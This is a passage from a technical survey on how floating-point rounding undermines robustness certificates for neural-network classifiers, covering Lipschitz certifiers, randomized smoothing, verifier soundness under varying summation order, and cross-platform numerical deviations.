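Here ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. (The verifiers in the previous section limited each pixel separately.) Within a distance ε, class t can lose at most L × ε of its lead. The answer therefore can't change if

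m(x) > L × ε

for every other class, each with its own L.

Suppose the network gives the digit 7 a score of 9.0 and the runner-up 6.0, and L is 5. At a distance of 0.3, the margin of 3.0 can shrink by at most 1.5, so 7 still wins and the certifier issues a certificate. The check succeeds for any distance below the certified radius, 3.0 / 5 = 0.6. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a common variant that uses one constant L for all the scores together, where the radius is margin / (√2 × L).

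A large lead does not prove robustness unless L is known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 photograph but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a small L had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

The certifier computes L from the weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. A ReLU never moves two values further apart. L is therefore at most the product of the hidden layers' spectral norms times the length of the difference between the two classes' output-layer weights. For example, two hidden layers with norms of 2 and 1.25 and a difference of length 2 give L = 5. The certifier does this once per network, after which each image needs only one run of the network and a few multiplications.

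The method suits image classifiers better than language models, because standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant. Most language models are transformers, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for image networks.

There was good reason to expect this method to tolerate rounding error. The product of the norms, L, is how much a change to the image would grow if every layer stretched it as much as possible, which rarely happens. L is therefore usually too high, and the certified radius is smaller than the real distance to the nearest adversarial example. FP32 rounding errors seem far smaller than that gap. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, thought that the errors in such networks would probably be very small, and that a certifier could track them as the network ran.

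### Errors in the certifier's own arithmetic

Rounding in the certifier's own calculation can affect a certificate even if the network runs without error. *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) looked for cases where the computed radius was slightly larger than the true one, and for adversarial examples between the two radii.

The simplest target was a linear classifier, which computes w·x + b and picks a class by the sign of the result. The input's distance to the boundary has an exact formula, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, so a radius computed from it leaves no margin for rounding error. The attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point values, looking for one on the other side.

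The attack's success rate depended on how the researchers measured the distance moved. When they used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can understate the distance, the attack succeeded against about half of randomly generated classifiers with up to 100 inputs. When they required a guaranteed upper bound on the distance to lie within the radius, the rate was about 5 per cent. For linear classifiers trained to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart, the highest rates were 23.24 per cent with the first method and 0.16 per cent with the second.

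They also attacked neural networks, but only with the looser measurement. They found an adversarial example for each test image, measured its distance, and ran a verifier at exactly that distance. A mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images on an ordinarily trained network, and the verifier β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 on a tiny one. Unlike Jia and Rinard, they used unaltered test images, but they fitted the distance to each image, and a certificate at a standard distance would seldom end so close to the boundary.

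Subtracting a small constant from every radius is no more reliable than the safety margin that Jia and Rinard rejected. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier whose radius was wrong by about 1,000. The relative error was still tiny because the radius was around 3 × 10¹⁶, but no fixed allowance would work for both this case and an ordinary one. Their defence computes the radius with directed rounding and reports the lower limit. This reduced the attack's success rate on the random linear classifiers to zero, but they didn't test it on neural networks.

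In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found worse errors in an existing Lipschitz certifier. For a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, rounding made it compute L as 0, so it certified every input at every distance. A separate programming mistake made L far too small when some layers had small weights. The researchers exploited this mistake by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer of an MNIST network and doubling those in the next, which barely changes the network's behaviour. The certifier then reported that 98.42 per cent of test images were correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

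The usual way of estimating a spectral norm also errs in the dangerous direction. The power method multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose again and again and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. No vector can be stretched by more than the true norm, so the estimate approaches it from below, and stopping early gives an L that is too small. Gram iteration approaches from above. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then undoes the multiplications with further square roots. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, the true norm is 2, and the two methods give:

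| Steps | Power method, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Tobler and colleagues built their certifier on Gram iteration and wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The certifier uses exact fractions, except where it rounds a number and adds the error to the bound. The checked proof shows that whenever the program certifies an output at a distance ε, no input within ε of the original gets a different class. On an MNIST network, it certified 95.74 per cent of the test images at a distance of 0.3. The exact arithmetic was slow, and computing the norms for a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours on a laptop.

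The proof defines the network's output in real arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues acknowledged that networks in practice use floating point and left that gap for future work.

### False certificates from the verified program

Murray tested the certifier on the three networks from the original evaluation. He ran them in strict IEEE 754 arithmetic and rechecked every counterexample with exact fractions.

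He first looked for any false certificate at all, at any distance. The search starts from a test image, uses an attack program to cross into another class, and then repeatedly halves the interval to close in on the boundary. It ends with two almost identical images on either side, one of which the certifier declares robust at a distance that includes the other. Murray stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each network, and repeated the search in two other formats:

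| Format the network ran in | Distances at which certificates were false |
|---|---|
| FP64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| FP32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FP16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

The method is therefore unsound despite its pessimism. As the distance shrinks, so do L × ε and the amount by which it overstates the danger, but the rounding error stays about the same size and eventually exceeds that overstatement. In FP32 this happens at distances far too small to matter to a user, but the FP16 distances are closer to the standard ones of 0.141 to 0.3.

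Murray then searched at the standard distances, starting from ordinary test images and allowing only the 256 brightness levels of a normal image file. He found no false certificates for the three networks as trained. A plausible explanation is that most images pass the check with room to spare and FP32 errors are tiny, but the search doesn't prove that no false certificates exist.

The certifier does not check how large those errors are, so someone who supplies the network can enlarge them. Murray added a huge constant to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and set the output layer's biases to cancel its effect. Suppose one of these neurons would normally output 1.23 and counts towards a score with a weight of 1. With a constant of 1,000,000 added, it outputs 1,000,001.23, and the output layer subtracts 1,000,000. In exact arithmetic the result is still 1.23. But neighbouring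 FP32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the neuron's output rounds to 1,000,001.25 and the result is 1.25. Each score adds up 128 such terms, with more rounding at every step. The difference between the running network and the exact one grew about a millionfold.

None of this changes the certifier's calculation much. L describes the difference between the scores of two images, and a constant added to both scores cancels, so the biases don't appear in the formula for L. The leads hardly change either. The altered MNIST network had an accuracy of 98.33 per cent, compared with 98.40 before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard distance. For 24 of them, Murray found another valid image within that distance that the network classified differently.

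| Network | Standard distance | Constant added | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

The counts are minimums, since the search can miss examples. The Dafny proof covers only networks without biases, so strictly it does not apply to these altered networks. That is a weak defence of the certificates, because Tobler and colleagues call the extension to biases straightforward and it would not change L. This caveat does not affect the tiny-distance counterexamples in FP32, because those networks have no biases.

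### A bound on the rounding error

Finding a Lipschitz constant for the network as it runs would not repair the certificates, because rounding makes the output jump, and any constant large enough to allow for the jumps would be useless. In the altered network, a hidden value near one million can only move in steps of 0.0625. If a change of 10⁻⁸ in the input moves that value by one step, the output moves six million times as far as the input, and an even smaller change could cause the same jump.

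Murray instead keeps L for the exact network and adds a separate limit on how far the running network can stray from it. Take a certified image x and any altered image x′ within ε. The argument goes from the running network to the exact one and back:

- The running network's lead at x′ is at least the exact lead at x′, minus an error E₁.
- The exact lead at x′ is at least the exact lead at x, minus L × ε.
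- The exact lead at x is at least the running network's lead at x, minus an error E₂.

The certifier therefore requires

lead at x > L × ε + E₁ + E₂.

In the earlier example, with a lead of 3.0 and L × ε = 1.5, the image still passes if the two errors add up to less than 1.5. E₂ concerns only the image x, but E₁ has to hold for every image within ε of x, and nobody can run the network on all of them.

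The certifier gets these errors by working forwards through the layers. Let D be the most that the running network's values can differ from the exact ones after a given layer. It starts at 0, because both versions receive the same input. At each layer,

new D = α × old D + β.

The factor α is slightly more than the layer's spectral norm, since the layer can stretch an error that it receives. The term β is the rounding error that the layer adds. For a layer with n inputs and unit roundoff u, its main part is about

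(n + 1) × u × ‖|W|‖ × r,

where ‖|W|‖ is the spectral norm of the weight matrix with its minus signs removed, and r is the largest possible size of the values entering the layer. The minus signs have to go because rounding errors depend on how large the terms are, even if the terms later cancel. The underlying error bound holds for any order of addition.

Adding one million to the bias of each of 128 neurons raises r to more than 11 million. With n = 128 in FP32, (n + 1) × u is about 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, so the allowance for the output layer is roughly 87 times the size of the weights involved. Murray's certifier approved no images at the standard distances for any of the three altered networks, and it rejected all the tiny-distance counterexamples.

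The error formulas fail if a number grows too large for its format, so the certifier must also rule out overflow for every image within ε. At each layer, it checks that the largest possible product and sum, including rounding, do not exceed the format's maximum. The check uses D from the previous layer, and the next D is valid only if the check succeeds, so the program alternates between checking for overflow and computing D.

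All of this depends on never underestimating the spectral norms. Fast formulas for an upper limit overstated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16 on these networks. Multiplied over all the layers, these overestimates would have made every certificate impossible. Murray kept Gram iteration but moved its large matrix multiplications from exact fractions to FP64, with a proved limit on the rounding error added at each step. The calculation then took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network. On the three image networks, each layer's result agreed with the exact method to within a few parts in 10¹¹.

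The worst-case values of D are usually much larger than the errors that occur. If there is time before deployment, the certifier can run the same network on the same image in FP64, measure how far the FP32 values are from the FP64 values, and add the much smaller worst-case error of the FP64 run. This replaces much of the guesswork in E₂. The FP64 run also shows how large the values inside the network are, which gives a smaller r and tightens E₁.

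### The cost in certified accuracy

The stricter check certifies fewer test cases. The table shows the percentage of test cases that each network classified correctly and the certifier approved. HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten letters and digits.

| Network | Rounding ignored | FP32, worst-case bounds | FP32, with FP64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
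| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy under the worst-case bounds, while the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers, loses less than one percentage point. The losses differ because the rounding allowance grows with the size of the whole input, whereas L × ε grows with the permitted change. The input is about 207 times as large as the permitted change for CIFAR-10 and about 35 times as large for EMNIST. Network width has a smaller effect. When Murray widened the layers of a HIGGS network from 128 neurons to 1,024, the loss in certified cases rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, and the FP64 measurements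 recovered about four fifths of it.

The method certifies nothing in FP16. Its bounds become useless as n × u approaches 1, and the program rejects any network that reaches 1. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs, so n × u is 1.5 in FP16. In BF16, any layer with 256 or more inputs would reach the limit. This is partly because the analysis assumes that the chip rounds every sum to the 16-bit format. Many matrix units add 16-bit products at higher precision, and Murray leaves modelling them to future work.

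For comparison, Murray ran ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich that also accounts for the network's rounding. ERAN tracks upper and lower limits through the network and widens them at every multiplication, so the allowances for rounding build up quickly. Its standard FP32 setting certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks, so Murray built a more generous version that deliberately undercounts the rounding. This version's certified accuracy fell from 41.26 per cent with rounding ignored to 3.00 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 54.54 to 0.69 per cent on 47-class EMNIST. On MNIST its certified accuracy barely fell, and at 96.73 per cent was higher than that of Murray's certifier. It took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU, while Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

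ERAN measures distance pixel by pixel, so Murray gave it a smaller region to certify, which favours ERAN in the comparison. But all five networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which favours Murray's method, and the tools might rank differently on ordinary networks.

The new certifier has less machine-checked code than the one it improves on. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, assuming ten standard properties of spectral norms. The program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of separate Python that nobody has formally verified. Its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the Dafny program's results on the three original networks, and Murray audited the rest by hand. He used generative AI to develop both the proofs and the program, but Rocq checks only the proofs.

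The proof also assumes standard rounding, which some software doesn't follow. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces extremely small FP32 results with zero, so he ran the networks with other software. He worked out how to extend the theory to cover this behaviour but hasn't checked the extension in Rocq. The Rocq proof also covers only one fixed order for adding the terms of each sum, although the argument on paper allows any order. The theory doesn't cover merged operations or specialised GPU kernels.

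### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify networks whose Lipschitz constants are unknown or far too large to use. The certifier adds random noise to an image many times, typically 100,000, and lets the network vote on the noisy copies. Each pixel's noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, the certified radius is

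σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. Brau and colleagues point out that this is a Lipschitz certificate too, with the noise rather than the weights setting the constant. Because p comes from a sample, there is a small chance, usually set at 0.1 per cent, that the certificate is wrong.

The theory assumes that if two images are close together, the ranges of results from adding noise to each almost entirely overlap, so a vote on one also provides information about the other. Voráček and Hein showed that floating-point addition can destroy this overlap, because rounding leaves information about the original number in the noisy one.

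Their smallest example has a single pixel and a classifier that subtracts a fixed number a, adds it back, and outputs 1 if the result exactly equals its input and 0 otherwise. In this example, a is 0.824 and the arithmetic has three significant digits. If the original pixel was 0.824 and the noise was −0.812, the noisy value is 0.012. Subtracting 0.824 gives −0.812, and adding it back gives 0.012, so the output is 1. If the original pixel was 0 and the noise was 0.0123, subtracting 0.824 gives −0.8117, which rounds to −0.812. Adding 0.824 back gives 0.012 instead of 0.0123, so the output is 0.

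In double precision with a = 210/255, the classifier returned 1 for nearly every noisy copy of a, and the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26. The point 0 is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82 from a, but the classifier returned 1 for only 46 per cent of its noisy copies, so the majority vote there was different.

The effect is stronger in images because every pixel carries a trace. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that the standard procedure certified at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They suggest that a dishonest company could attach such a classifier to a normal one and have it take over only near a known test set. As with the Szeged network, this requires control of the model. They found no substantial difference between the standard certificates and sound ones on the ordinary trained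 classifiers they tested.

Their repair adds whole-number noise instead of floating-point noise, which works because pixels in an image file are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The program draws the noise directly from a rounded version of the normal distribution. It calculates the probability of each value in advance to high precision and picks values using random integers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so no trace remains. The corrected procedure certified a radius of only 0.6 in the one-pixel example, less than the 0.82 that separates the two inputs.

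On real networks, the repair added little computing time when the program reused the same noise for every image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image then took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, but it took 31.70 seconds with fresh noise each time. The share of images certified at each distance changed by less than half a percentage point. The repair needs less computation than Murray's because smoothing makes no assumptions about how the underlying network computes its answers. Any rounding inside the network is part of the function being voted on, provided that the network runs the same way in certification and in use.

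## Networks verified in theory but not as deployed

Murray's certifier and the repaired version of randomized smoothing can support claims about a running network only if it runs the way their proofs assume. An operator may not know in advance how it will run, because the order of the additions can change with the batch size or a software update, and atomic additions can change it between two runs of the same program. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue that every leading verifier they know of fails to guarantee the safety of a network used under such conditions.

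### Two definitions of a correct certificate

Under the earlier definition, a network is robust at an image of class t if fₜ(x′) > fᵢ(x′) for every other class i and every valid image x′ within ε of that image. Here, f is the model in real arithmetic. A verifier has theoretical soundness if it certifies robustness only when this condition holds.

The deployed network doesn't have a single f. Its scores also depend on an environment e, which includes the number format, the order of every sum and the way the chip rounds. The corresponding statement is

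fₜᵉ(x′) > fᵢᵉ(x′)

for every other class i, every valid image x′ within ε, and every environment e in which the network might run. A verifier has practical soundness if its certificates guarantee this. If the order of addition can vary from run to run, each possible order counts as another e, so the certificate has to hold even for the unluckiest order.

A property that holds for a network in real arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs, and vice versa. Jia and Rinard found certificates that were true of the real-arithmetic model but false of the running network. Rounding can also make a counterexample disappear. For *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues translated the networks from 208 problems with known counterexamples, all found by a verifier, into C code. For two of the problems, none of the known counterexamples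 worked on the C version.

### Interval bounds on a sum

Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest ways to verify a network. The verifier replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit and carries the limits through the layers. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − 3y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.2. The lower limit is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the upper limit is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. If the final lower limit for class t is above the upper limit for every other class, the verifier issues a certificate.

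With directed rounding, the exact answer always stays between the limits, whatever order the verifier uses. The network's answer may not. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, illustrates this with the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in double precision, where neighbouring numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart:

| | Large number first: (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | Small numbers first: (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ |
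|---|---|---|
| Network, after one addition | 2⁵³ | 2 |
| Network, final result | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 |
| Verifier's limits, after one addition | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Verifier's limits, final | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 | 2⁵³ + 2 to 2⁵³ + 2 |

The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2, and both pairs of final limits include it, so the verifier is theoretically sound in either order. But if the verifier adds the small numbers first and the network adds the large one first, the verifier's limits are both 2⁵³ + 2, while the network computes 2⁵³. If the next step subtracts 2⁵³, the verifier's limits are both 2, and the network's result is 0.

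When the verifier and the network add numbers in the same order and use the same number format, the verifier's limits contain the network's result. Suppose the two numbers the network is about to add lie within the verifier's limits. Their exact sum is at least the sum of the two lower limits. The network rounds to the nearest number, which never gives less than the verifier's rounding down, so the network's result can't fall below the verifier's new lower limit. The same reasoning applies to the upper limit and to every later addition. Szász and colleagues prove that the limits can miss the network's result when the order differs.

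A difference in precision can also put the network's result outside the verifier's limits. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, a verifier working in double precision calculates both limits as 1. A network running in FP32 adds in the same order but gets 0, because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. Limits calculated in FP32 do cover a network that runs in double precision and adds in the same order, because every FP32 number is also a double-precision number.

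### Why the worst order may be hard to find

A single neuron can add thousands of numbers, which is too many for a verifier to try every order of addition and keep the smallest and largest results. A sum of three numbers can be grouped in only 3 ways, but a sum of ten can be grouped in more than 34 million ways and a sum of twenty in about 8 × 10²¹.

The number of possibilities doesn't by itself make the problem hard. A computer can sort a million names in a moment, though they have far more possible arrangements, because it doesn't need to try them all. Szász and colleagues suspect that no comparable shortcut exists for finding the extreme results of a floating-point sum. They hypothesize, but have not proved, that the problem is NP-hard, which would mean that no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P equals NP, which is an open question.

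Kao and Wang's *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors* proves that a related problem is NP-hard, namely finding the order of addition with the smallest worst-case error when a sum has both positive and negative terms, as sums in neural networks usually do. A verifier instead needs to find the worst order, and needs the number the computer would actually return rather than a bound on its error. The theorem therefore makes the Szeged hypothesis more plausible but doesn't settle it.

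The hypothesis also concerns only exact limits. Looser limits that hold for every order are easy to calculate with the standard bound from earlier, (n − 1) × unit roundoff × the sum of the terms' sizes. For 2⁵³ + 1 + 1, this bound is just over 2, so every order must give a result within about 2 of the exact sum, a range that includes both results in the table. Murray's allowance for rounding in dense networks uses the same kind of bound.

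Such limits can be too wide to prove anything, but knowing the order of the additions often allows much narrower ones. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation Algorithms* (2021) treats a sum as a tree of additions and derives error bounds for any such tree. If a program adds 1,024 numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, each number passes through 10 additions, whereas the first number passes through 1,023 if the program adds from left to right. The factor in the worst-case bound is therefore about 100 times smaller for the pairwise sum, but a verifier that has to allow for every order can't use the smaller factor.

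### Networks that respond to their environment

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. Accuracy was 98.11 per cent in one environment, the same as for the MNIST network used in the 2021 backdoor experiment, and 0.11 per cent in another. The designers had made the network give wrong answers when the arithmetic changed. Random error would not push accuracy so far below the roughly 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten digits.

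Researchers ran ten verifier configurations on one test that depended on numerical precision and three that depended on the order of addition. A configuration failed if it certified a network that misbehaved when run with a different precision or order of addition.

- All ten failed the precision test.
- All ten passed the easiest order test.
- Results on the middle order test were mixed.
- All ten failed the hardest order test.

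A verifier can pass an order test without accounting for other orders. In the sum above, a verifier that adds the large number first gets limits wide enough to include both results. It would therefore not certify a network that depended on the difference between them, even though it calculated with only one order. This is probably why the results varied with the test and the verifier.

The experiment shows that none of the ten configurations is practically sound, but it does not measure how often ordinary certificates are wrong. These networks contain sums that nobody would expect normal training to produce, and Murray's search found no false certificates for ordinarily trained networks at the standard distances. The result matters most when the supplier of a network has a reason to deceive the person checking it. Murray points out that the environment itself is the trigger, so an attacker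 doesn't have to alter the input, whereas the backdoor in the 2021 attack needed a bright pixel in the input.

### Fixing the environment

The most direct response is to choose one deterministic environment, model it exactly and run the network only there. The verifier then has to consider only one order of addition. If it adds in that order and in the same number format, ordinary interval bounds are enough, and they take roughly twice as much computation as running the network once. Szász also stresses that environments need to be defined precisely.

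Verifying a network as deployed is hard because the files in which people exchange networks don't contain the necessary information. Manino and colleagues note that ONNX, a common format, doesn't prescribe the order of the arithmetic, so one file can give different results on different platforms. GPU libraries choose an order when the program runs. GPU matrix units also add products in groups and cut off low-order bits, so a verifier that rounds after every addition would model the wrong arithmetic. Even if an engineer models all of this correctly, the next software update may invalidate the certificate.

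Networks on small devices are easier to verify as deployed. The programs onnx2c and keras2c turn a network into plain C code for microcontrollers, the simple chips in appliances and sensors. The code specifies the order of the multiplications and additions, and the compiler keeps that order unless someone allows it to rearrange the arithmetic. An engineer can then check the code with a software verifier, a general tool that looks for errors in programs and models numbers as the computer stores them.

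Manino and colleagues give an example of what such a tool can find. SoftSign, defined as x / (|x| + 1), is a common replacement for the S-shaped activation functions called sigmoids because it takes less computation. In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as x increases, so a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would declare the SoftSign code correct. In FP32, however, the code gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the second input gives 16.00000286, which FP32 has to round to 16.00000381. The denominator therefore grows by more than the numerator, and the result goes down.

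Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small problems, to test how well software verifiers handle neural networks. The property to be checked holds in 450 of the problems and fails in 462. For functions of a single number, they found the right answer by trying every possible FP32 input. They designed many of the other problems so that the answer followed from the construction. They gave each of eight tools 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per problem.

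| Tool | Correct answers | False alarms | Unsafe programs declared safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the tools answered 11 per cent of the problems correctly and 3 per cent incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. Most of the errors were false alarms, which waste engineers' time but don't produce false certificates. Only PeSCo classified unsafe programs as safe. Some of the false alarms came from standard mathematical functions, such as exponentials and sines, whose code the tools normally don't have. Including one library's code for these functions eliminated nearly all the errors by CBMC and Pinaka on the affected problems, but CPAChecker and PeSCo then gave more answers, most of which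 were wrong.

Network size is the main obstacle. The average success rate was 42 per cent for single layers that handled between 2 and 10 numbers, but below 10 per cent for every group of complete networks. The collection includes 296 problems about small control networks, which have 64 to 256 neurons per layer and perform tasks such as balancing a pole or docking a spacecraft. CBMC solved 80 of these, and the other seven tools solved none. ESBMC, the most successful of the tools that made no errors, solved 16 of 108 problems about another type of network, and 10 of those 16 involved layers four neurons wide. By comparison, Manino and colleagues report that the best verifiers that assume exact arithmetic can handle more than a million neurons.

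The tools have not improved steadily. The 2024 version of ESBMC gave 162 correct answers, the 2025 version gave 231 correct and ten wrong, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none wrong. Manino and colleagues are among ESBMC's developers, and an earlier edition of their collection had exposed a serious fault in the tool. After they repaired it, ESBMC's wrong answers on the present collection fell from 295 to none. Users would have had little chance of noticing the fault without problems whose answers were already known.

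### Allowing for every order

If the environment can't be fixed, the verifier has to widen its limits to cover every possible order of execution. GPUPoly, the part of ERAN that Murray used for comparison, is designed to produce limits that contain all results possible under different rounding modes and orders of execution, according to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020). It rounds its own calculations outwards. To allow for the network's order, it also moves the terms of every sum to the next representable number. This doubles the memory needed and more than doubles the number of operations.

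Moving each term by one step isn't always enough, because the rounding error in a sum depends on the size of the running total, which may be far larger than the term. For example, a network might add 2⁵³ and eight 1s in double precision. If it starts with 2⁵³, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 2⁵³. If the verifier adds the 1s first, it lowers each 1 by a tiny amount and lowers 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ − 1. Its lower limit is then just under 2⁵³ + 7, which rounds down to 2⁵³ + 6, so the network's result is well below the limit. Whether GPUPoly would miss such a result in practice depends on the order in which it adds the terms, but the adjustment alone doesn't rule this out.

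In February 2026, Szász of the Szeged group presented an algorithm designed to handle any order of addition and two verifiers that use it, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. He reported that only this approach could bound the errors behind the group's order and precision backdoors. The presentation gave no network sizes or running times, and the work was still being prepared for publication, so it is unclear whether the bounds are tight enough to certify useful networks.

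Murray's particle-physics networks are probably the largest so far with useful certificates that allow for FP32 rounding. The biggest has five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 4.2 million weights. Murray's pen-and-paper argument covers any order of addition but assumes standard rounding. Murray also found that when the network ran in double precision, both Murray's certifier and GPUPoly certified exactly as many images as they did with rounding ignored. Double precision is slow on many chips, but for a small network in a critical system, the slowdown may be better than losing half of the certificates.

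FMIPVerify, the mixed-integer method tested on shrunken images, has so far handled only networks that Murray describes as an order of magnitude smaller than those Murray evaluated. Its solver also rounds, which is a separate problem.

### Arithmetic in which order doesn't matter

Fixed-point arithmetic removes the problem instead of bounding it. It stores each number as a whole number with an agreed scale, so with a scale of one hundredth, 3.42 becomes 342. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as no total exceeds the available space. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 131,000 such products. The program still has to round when it scales the total back down to 8 bits, but it can round once, after the sum is complete, using a rule the verifier also knows.

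The mixed-integer encoding described earlier, which matches such arithmetic bit for bit, solved significantly more problems on most of its test sets than methods that reason about individual bits. On problems both could solve, it took about a tenth of the time.

Converting a network to fixed point has drawbacks. Szász notes that networks often lose considerable accuracy when their developers reduce the precision. The converted network is also a different function from the original, so a certificate for one doesn't apply to the other. Many language models described as quantized store only their weights as small whole numbers and convert them back to floating point before multiplying, so the order of addition can still affect the result.

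A floating-point network can have the same advantage if its numbers are suitable. *Spec2Weights* (2026), a paper on networks that a language model writes from a specification, gives a precise condition. Each layer's terms must be whole-number multiples of some power of 2. For each neuron, the verifier adds up the absolute values of all the terms, including the bias, in units of that power. If the total never exceeds 2²⁴ for any permitted input, and the numbers stay within the format's range, then FP32 calculates every partial sum exactly, whatever the order of addition. This is because no partial sum can be larger than that total, and FP32 can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴.

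For example, a neuron with no bias might take as input all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, as whole numbers from 0 to 255. It meets the condition if all its weights are whole numbers between −21 and 21, since 3,072 × 255 × 21 is about 16.5 million and 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million. Ordinary training doesn't produce such coarse weights, so an engineer would have to train or convert the network to meet this limit.

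If every layer meets the condition and the number of possible inputs is small enough, a computer can run the network on all of them, and the results amount to a proof for every order of addition. The networks in *Spec2Weights* do well-defined tasks, such as checking a completed Sudoku grid or finding distances in a maze, which are very different from recognising photographs. Their certificates require at least FP32 precision in every multiplication and addition, and apply only to inputs the network was designed for. One shortest-path network reports any distance above 4,096 as 4,096, so software that uses it has to treat that answer as a warning.

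## Audits on one machine, deployment on another

Most auditors of neural networks run a sample of test inputs and report the failure rate, rather than trying to prove something about every possible input. This avoids the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic, because the network runs on a real machine. But that machine usually belongs to the auditor. The company that deploys the network may use a different chip or different software, and the rounding will then differ.

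### How much ordinary models differ

The first broad measurements came from tests on image classifiers. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme ran the same networks on the same inputs on 75 platforms and got up to 26 different sets of scores. The 64 CPU platforms produced between 3 and 16 different sets, depending on the network. The differences came mainly from how many numbers a processor's instructions handle at once and how many cores share the work. Each of the 11 GPU platforms could be uniquely identified by its scores.

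Some GPUs also gave different scores from one session to the next because of how TensorFlow chose a convolution method, not because of atomic additions. TensorFlow timed several methods before the first run and kept the fastest, so a small delay could change which one it used. On one P100 GPU, 33 repeated runs produced four different results.

The labels rarely changed. In an illustration by Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors and one AMD processor all classify a clear image as a shirt, with confidences that differ only in the eighth decimal place. For a borderline image, the Intel processors output "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011 and the AMD processor outputs "coat" with 0.49999996.

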